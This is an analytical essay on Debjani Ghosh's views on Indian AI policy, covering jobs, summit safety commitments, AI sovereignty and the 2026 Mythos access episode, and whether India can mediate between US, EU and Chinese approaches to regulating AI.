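She is optimistic about jobs but not complacent. She told ANI that India has experience with job losses from earlier technologies and that the difference now is speed. In her signed message in NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), she wrote that India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million, depending on choices made now. She thanked NASSCOM and the consultancy BCG for partnering on the report, so the industry helped produce these numbers.

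By July 2026 Ghosh was describing the work more clearly, as a "human sandwich", a phrase she thought came from Dan Shipper. A person frames the task, AI does much of the work, and a person checks the result and applies judgement. Indian workers have long competed on the cost of their labour, and Ghosh hopes they will move to competing on judgement, which pays more. Only a few people would build AI systems, but a large share of office workers would need training to use them and check their output.

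But many people learn that judgement by doing the junior work that now goes to AI. A later version of NITI Aayog's list of opinion articles includes one, with no author listed, whose title warns that entry-level jobs may become scarce. Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa (2026), in *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it*, are more worried than Ghosh. They write that educated young Indians already have fewer middle-skill jobs, that many new jobs are in low-productivity farming or informal services, and that AI threatens office work too. Training alone can't help people if employers have few good jobs to offer, and although Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa also recommend AI training, they want it alongside new productive jobs outside farming.

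### Impact or adoption?

Deshmukh and Samdub argue that the summit's language of impact produced "a preference for spectacle over meaningful impact". They write that governments and companies made vague commitments focused on adoption, while the new investments went into data centres. They don't reject the idea of impact, but want people to demand evidence and compare what AI's promoters promise with what they deliver. Ghosh makes much the same complaint about pilots and innovation stories, so their criticism applies more to the summit than to her test.

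Aneja (2026) says more specifically in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* that Indian policy discussions have come to treat impact as adoption, counting sectors, users and languages. Those counts don't show whether a system works or what new risks it creates. "Impact has two halves; we are counting one," she writes. She proposes independent evaluation, backed by the government's power as a very large buyer. The government could refuse to buy systems without proof that they perform well in Indian languages and are safe where officials will use them, and it could require monitoring afterwards for high-stakes uses.

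One objection is that evaluation is slow and AI changes quickly, so a tool may be out of date before its trial ends. The methods are also immature. Aneja cites a review of 445 tests for language models, only 16% of which used rigorous methods to compare models. But these are better reasons to check continuously than not to check at all, and the Odisha pilot shows that researchers can set up a comparison while a tool is still spreading. Ghosh wants common "impact standards", which fits well with Aneja's proposal. She doesn't say in the interview who should apply them, and the organisations that submit success stories have an obvious interest in who does.

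### Was safety pushed aside?

Another criticism is that talk of impact crowded out safety. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had already written in January, in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, that the summits' original safety vision had "diluted over time". Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's, which refers to "secure and trusted AI" instead. In Seoul, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), while the New Delhi pledges, from 13 developers, covered only usage data and language testing.

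Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who co-chaired the summit's safety working group, disputes the criticism. In a notice for his podcast interview, which appears below the transcript of Singh and Ghosh, Carnegie India calls the idea that India left frontier risks behind a "narrative" and promises to set the record straight. The wording is Carnegie's, but other evidence supports him. His group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI in the Global South. An attendee wrote in IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that there was so much emphasis on cooperation and shared tools that the event almost seemed like a return to the first safety summit.

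Both sides are partly right. Safety work continued at the summit, but the main text that governments signed didn't mention it by that name. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped win wider support, since the United States signed in New Delhi after declining to in Paris. Counting words is a crude way to measure attention to safety. The company pledges are stronger evidence that it was neglected, because better language testing does little to stop someone from using a powerful model for a cyberattack.

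Some people defend the change of focus on its merits. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms* argues that talk of existential risk often draws attention away from present problems such as misinformation, job losses and energy use. The complaint is reasonable, but a country can work on both, and severe AI accidents would harm poorer countries too.

Ghosh treats safety mainly as a condition for everyday use. She says invisible AI "has to be safe", and she wants people to learn to use AI tools safely and workers to verify what AI produces. She also worries about foreign suppliers cutting India off, which is a risk to national security more than a danger from AI itself. She doesn't discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control in the Carnegie interview or in her quoted remarks to ANI and IANS. In May 2026 NITI Aayog listed an article called "Mythos wake-up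 call: Questions India must answer", apparently about Anthropic's Mythos model, but didn't name its author.

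## India between the United States, the European Union and China

As of late 2026, the American, European and Chinese approaches to AI rules are distinct enough for India to take a position between them, although none is entirely settled.

The European Union has a single binding law on AI, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and puts separate duties on companies that build general-purpose models. These duties take effect in stages, and the EU has moved to postpone some of the strictest.

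The United States has no equivalent federal law. The federal government mostly lets companies develop AI as they see fit, while some states, including California, have passed safety laws for the largest developers. The federal government can still act quickly when it sees a threat to national security, as it did in June 2026.

China regulates AI services one type at a time. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register with the authorities, keep its output within political limits and label that output. The state also steers money and research towards the technologies it wants and has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

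India has no AI law. Its government's guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, which puts India closer to the United States than to the European Union. 9DASHLINE describes India's digital public infrastructure as an emerging "third way" between a market-centred American model and a state-centred Chinese one. It also points out that Google and Walmart lead the UPI payments market, so the third way relies heavily on American companies.

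### Who called India a bridge?

A bridge country would need each side to trust it, and it would have to carry proposals and answers between them. It would also need something to offer, because governments that can talk directly have little reason to go through a third country.

It was the minister Smriti Irani, not Ghosh, who described India as a bridge. Chhabria reports that Irani was speaking at Davos about BRICS, a bloc of developing nations that includes India and China, when she called India "one of the bridges between the Global North and the Global South". She added that India could be a bridge "no matter the conversation or geography", which is broad enough to include AI, but she wasn't talking about AI rules. China also usually sides with developing countries at the UN, so a country that links North and South doesn't necessarily link the United States with China.

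In the same article, Ghosh presents India as an example of trust and inclusion for others to learn from. Her remarks at the Carnegie summit in April 2025, as reported by The Tribune, were about how India should compete, not about India as a bridge. She thought AI was rewriting "the rules of competition" and advised India to prioritise key supply chains and double down on research.

Ghosh is not known to have called India a bridge between the American, European and Chinese approaches, so that role has to be inferred from her other remarks. The inference is hard to draw because when she mentions the United States and China, she nearly always treats them as technology powers that India has to catch up with or buy from, and rarely as countries writing competing rules.

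### Ghosh's picture of power

Ghosh described this most fully to the civil servants in Mussoorie in April 2026. According to Anand S, she said that AI could add $17–26 trillion to the world economy by 2035, and that 80% of this would go to the United States and China because they had invested first. She wanted India to aim for 10%, or $1.7–2.6 trillion.

The write-up gives no source for either the total or the 80%. The total probably comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which in 2023 put AI's economic potential at $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. That rounds to the same range, and Ghosh told the officers that her team had adapted other McKinsey work for India. If McKinsey is the source, the figure's meaning has changed, because McKinsey was estimating what AI could be worth if organisations used it fully, not forecasting that they would do so by 2035. The 80% share is harder to trace and is best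 treated as Ghosh's own claim unless the calculation behind it is found.

The 10% target is very ambitious, since India produces less than 4% of the world's output at market prices. The write-up cites a NITI Aayog estimate that AI could add $1.4–1.9 trillion in 18 priority sectors, which reaches only the lower part of Ghosh's range.

The target is also in tension with speaking for the Global South. If the United States and China took 80%, India's 10% would be half of what was left for the rest of the world, including Europe. Ghosh wants to change the 80%, so she isn't proposing to take India's share from Africa. But the target is a national one, and other developing countries could reasonably see India as a competitor for the same money.

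Ghosh then described the supply chain for computer chips. American companies dominate the software for designing them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Japan and South Korea supply materials, Taiwan has the leading factories, and China dominates critical minerals. India has engineers and minerals, but it lacks the factories and can't process the minerals. Ghosh said that "sovereignty has to come with trusted alliances." She thought full sovereignty was close to impossible in established technologies like chips but more realistic in some newer ones.

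That's sensible advice for a buyer, but it creates a problem for a country that wants to mediate. Apart from the minerals, nearly every chokepoint on Ghosh's list is in the United States or a country friendly to it, so if India chose its alliances by this list, it would be mostly on the American side.

### Learning from China

Ghosh treats China as an example to learn from as well as a threat. A year before the Mussoorie talk, she and Sharad Sharma, founder of the Indian software think tank iSPIRT, wrote the NITI Aayog discussion paper *Beyond Planning* (Ghosh and Sharma, 2025). In it, they call the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" a "masterclass in coordinated industrial policy". They report that China spent about $496 billion on research and development in 2024, or 2.68% of its national income, against roughly 0.7% in India. Besides money, they credit China's success to concentrating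 on ten industries, tying universities to state-owned and private companies, and checking whether the plans were carried out. They conclude that India needs a task force to publish regular progress reports and hold people to account.

The spending gap is real and the advice is reasonable, but the paper is weak evidence about China. Most of its numbered citations lead to the Wikipedia article on the plan. It dates the chatbot Ernie Bot to 2020, about three years too early. According to the title of one source it lists, the plan has not met its goals, but Ghosh and Sharma never discuss this. They also don't ask how much of the spending was wasted, which matters to India because it has much less to spend.

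Ghosh returned to the subject in March 2026 with "China's big tech push, lessons for India", an article in India Today. The links in NITI Aayog's list of articles show that she wrote it with B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, who has served as NITI Aayog's chief executive. A willingness to learn from China would help an Indian mediator. But the discussion paper covers Chinese research and industry and doesn't discuss how China regulates AI, so it doesn't show Ghosh trying to reconcile Chinese rules with anyone else's.

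### Does India need its own model?

Ghosh's statements on sovereign AI seem to conflict. In Mussoorie, an officer asked whether a government with limited money should adopt AI early or wait. Ghosh answered that waiting would keep India a consumer of technology, and that India should pick five uses and "go all in". In her view, it didn't matter which model those uses ran on. "Why do we want a sovereign model?" she asked, according to Anand S. "Sovereignty should be at the data layer."

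In the Carnegie India podcast published on 2 July, the host suggested that India's real advantage was deploying AI widely. Ghosh did not agree "at all". Without frontier research, she said, India would be spreading "imported intelligence" that other countries had made from Indian data and sold back to it. A supplier might also cut off access after Indian industry, schools and hospitals had come to depend on it. She was "dead against diffusion without having the machinery" to control what was being diffused, and said that India had to do frontier research as well as deploy AI widely.

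The two views are compatible, because being able to build or adapt a good model is different from building the best one in the world. India could take an open model, meaning one that anyone can download, train it further on Indian data and run it on computers in India. It would then control the data and own some of the machinery without trying to beat OpenAI. The downloaded model would also keep working if its developer later stopped sharing it. On this reading, Ghosh asked in July for a safeguard that does not require the expensive race she rejected in April.

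Ghosh already expressed some of the July view in her April talk, when she told the officers that leadership in AI required strength in models as well as in energy, computing and applications.

But this reading resolves only part of the conflict. In July Ghosh explicitly asked for frontier research and for intelligence "built from the ground up", which goes further than adapting someone else's model. Her worry about being cut off also makes India's choice of model very important. Suppose a hospital keeps its records on Indian servers but pays an American company for the model that reads them. If the company withdraws the model, the hospital still has its records but loses the service. Sovereignty over data alone doesn't protect against the danger Ghosh described in July.

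In April Ghosh also stressed that India's money was finite and warned against trying to do everything. But in July she wanted both frontier research and diffusion, without saying what India should give up to pay for them.

In late April, between the two statements, The Goan's column *India's AI pivot* (2026) summarised a Mint article by Ghosh and V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser. They argued that leadership in AI would depend on "diffusion at scale" rather than on innovation alone, and that spreading AI could also advance technological sovereignty. Their argument is closer to the April statement's emphasis than to July's, although the word "alone" leaves room for research.

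Ghosh seems to have held both ideas throughout, but gave much more weight to domestic capability by July. The two statements do conflict on whether the choice of model matters. Part of the difficulty is that "sovereignty" can refer to data, models, computers or all of them. Experts in New Delhi were still discussing how to define and measure it in December 2026, according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026).

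### Two shocks in between

Two events between April and July made the risk of losing access to foreign AI much more concrete. The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chaudhuri, *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, 2026), one day before the Mussoorie talk. The model is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. ThePrint reported that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among them. India's finance minister called in the heads of banks, and the electronics ministry opened talks with Anthropic. The payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs asked to test their own systems with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

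These companies had a practical reason to worry. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, organisations with access to it can fix their systems first, while the rest stay exposed to anyone who builds a similar model. Pradhan (2026), in *The Making of a Mythos*, calls this an asymmetry in access and recommends that India update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure, which would help whether or not Anthropic ever gave India access.

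The June restriction was much broader. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to limit its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Anthropic could not build nationality checks in that time, so it withdrew both models altogether, according to *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (García-Herrero and Dutta, ThePrint, 2026). Users in more than a hundred countries lost access overnight. Kapoor and Zutshi wrote that India had by then asked for access to Mythos, and that the American controls disrupted that too. Anthropic has since released newer models to the public, so the withdrawal did not permanently end foreign access.

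Ghosh doesn't say that these events changed her mind, though they may have. She names neither Mythos nor the June order in the podcast, and she talks about a cut-off as something that hasn't happened yet: "I hope it never happens, but what if it does?" This would be odd just after 12 June, unless she was imagining something much larger than the loss of two models. The podcast may therefore have been recorded before the order, but Carnegie India gives only its publication date.

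Ghosh mentions that her article on the subject had come out that morning. A later copy of NITI Aayog's list includes "India shouldn't shy away from frontier AI", which could be that article, but the list gives no author or date for it. If it is hers, its publication date would show when the podcast was recorded.

The "Mythos wake-up call" article that NITI Aayog listed in May would be better evidence of a link, but nothing confirms who wrote it. Ghosh could plausibly have done so, since she co-wrote at least three other articles on the list, including the Mint column.

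### Whose side is India on?

India's foreign policy makes it harder for the country to act as a bridge. During the New Delhi summit, India signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on technology supply chains. Writing in 9DASHLINE, Kushang Mishra describes the declaration as an effort to counter China's dominance in critical minerals and calls India's signing a blow to its talk of data sovereignty. He also contrasts India, which treats large technology companies as essential infrastructure, with Brazil, which wants clearer legal duties for them.

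Ghosh's quoted remarks don't mention Pax Silica. Membership fits her advice on trusted alliances very well, since the United States and friendly countries control most of the chokepoints she listed. But it fits a role between the United States and China much less well, because Beijing has little reason to see a member of a group formed to reduce Chinese influence as neutral. Beijing already had reasons to doubt India's neutrality, since Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020 and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps.

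Joining the American side did not protect India from American controls either. At the summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios urged countries to pursue their own sovereign AI capability. Less than four months later, his government's order cut off users in India and everywhere else outside the United States. Signing Pax Silica may still bring India minerals, investment or chips, but it did not secure India's access to the best models when the order came.

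India has models of its own. At the summit, the Indian company Sarvam AI launched two, the larger with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They make India less dependent on foreign models, especially for work in Indian languages, and are roughly the kind of machinery Ghosh asks for. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported that Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan had warned of "technological colonisation" and that the June restriction made his warning more credible.

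A model trained in India still runs on foreign-designed chips, but a cutoff of chips would take longer to have an effect than a cutoff of foreign models. Chips that India has already bought keep working after an export ban, while a foreign company can, within an hour, switch off a model it runs on its own computers. Domestic models therefore offer useful protection in an emergency, even if they are weaker than the best American ones. They don't give India enough technological power to make the American or Chinese government listen.

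### Can a dependent country mediate?

Mediators don't have to be independent of the countries they mediate between. Qatar hosts a large American air base, and it also hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. It was useful because both sides could talk there, not because it was as powerful as either. On this view, India's need for American chips doesn't disqualify it as a mediator.

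India has some of what it would need. It belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and the United States, China and many EU countries all signed the New Delhi Declaration. It also has a huge market and many engineers. The Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* suggests using the technology and support offices that multinational companies run in India as leverage to get Mythos. Companies with thousands of staff in Bengaluru have their own reasons to want Indian systems kept safe.

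Dependence can be an advantage in some negotiations. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) argues that AI governance is becoming a contest over access. A country that has just lost access knows what a fair rule might include, such as advance notice before a supplier withdraws a model that banks or hospitals use. India could propose this to both American and Chinese suppliers, and European governments worried about their own dependence might well support it.

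The other advice India received in 2026 fits poorly with mediation. Chaudhuri wants a trusted corridor between India and the United States to secure access to frontier models. This might work well for India, but special treatment from Washington would make it harder to represent countries that had none. García-Herrero and Dutta want India to help lead a coalition against future cut-offs. A coalition of buyers could bargain much harder than India alone, but it would be a party to the dispute rather than a mediator. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, is relatively hopeful about such middle paths. She thinks complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

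The coalition seems the better fit for India's position, and for Ghosh's. She worries that supply could be cut off and wants alliances India can trust, which are a buyer's concerns. The New Delhi Declaration shows that India can get rival powers to sign the same text, but it is voluntary and general enough that none of them had to change its rules. Stronger evidence would be a specific proposal that India negotiated between Washington, Brussels and Beijing and that at least one of them changed its position to accept.
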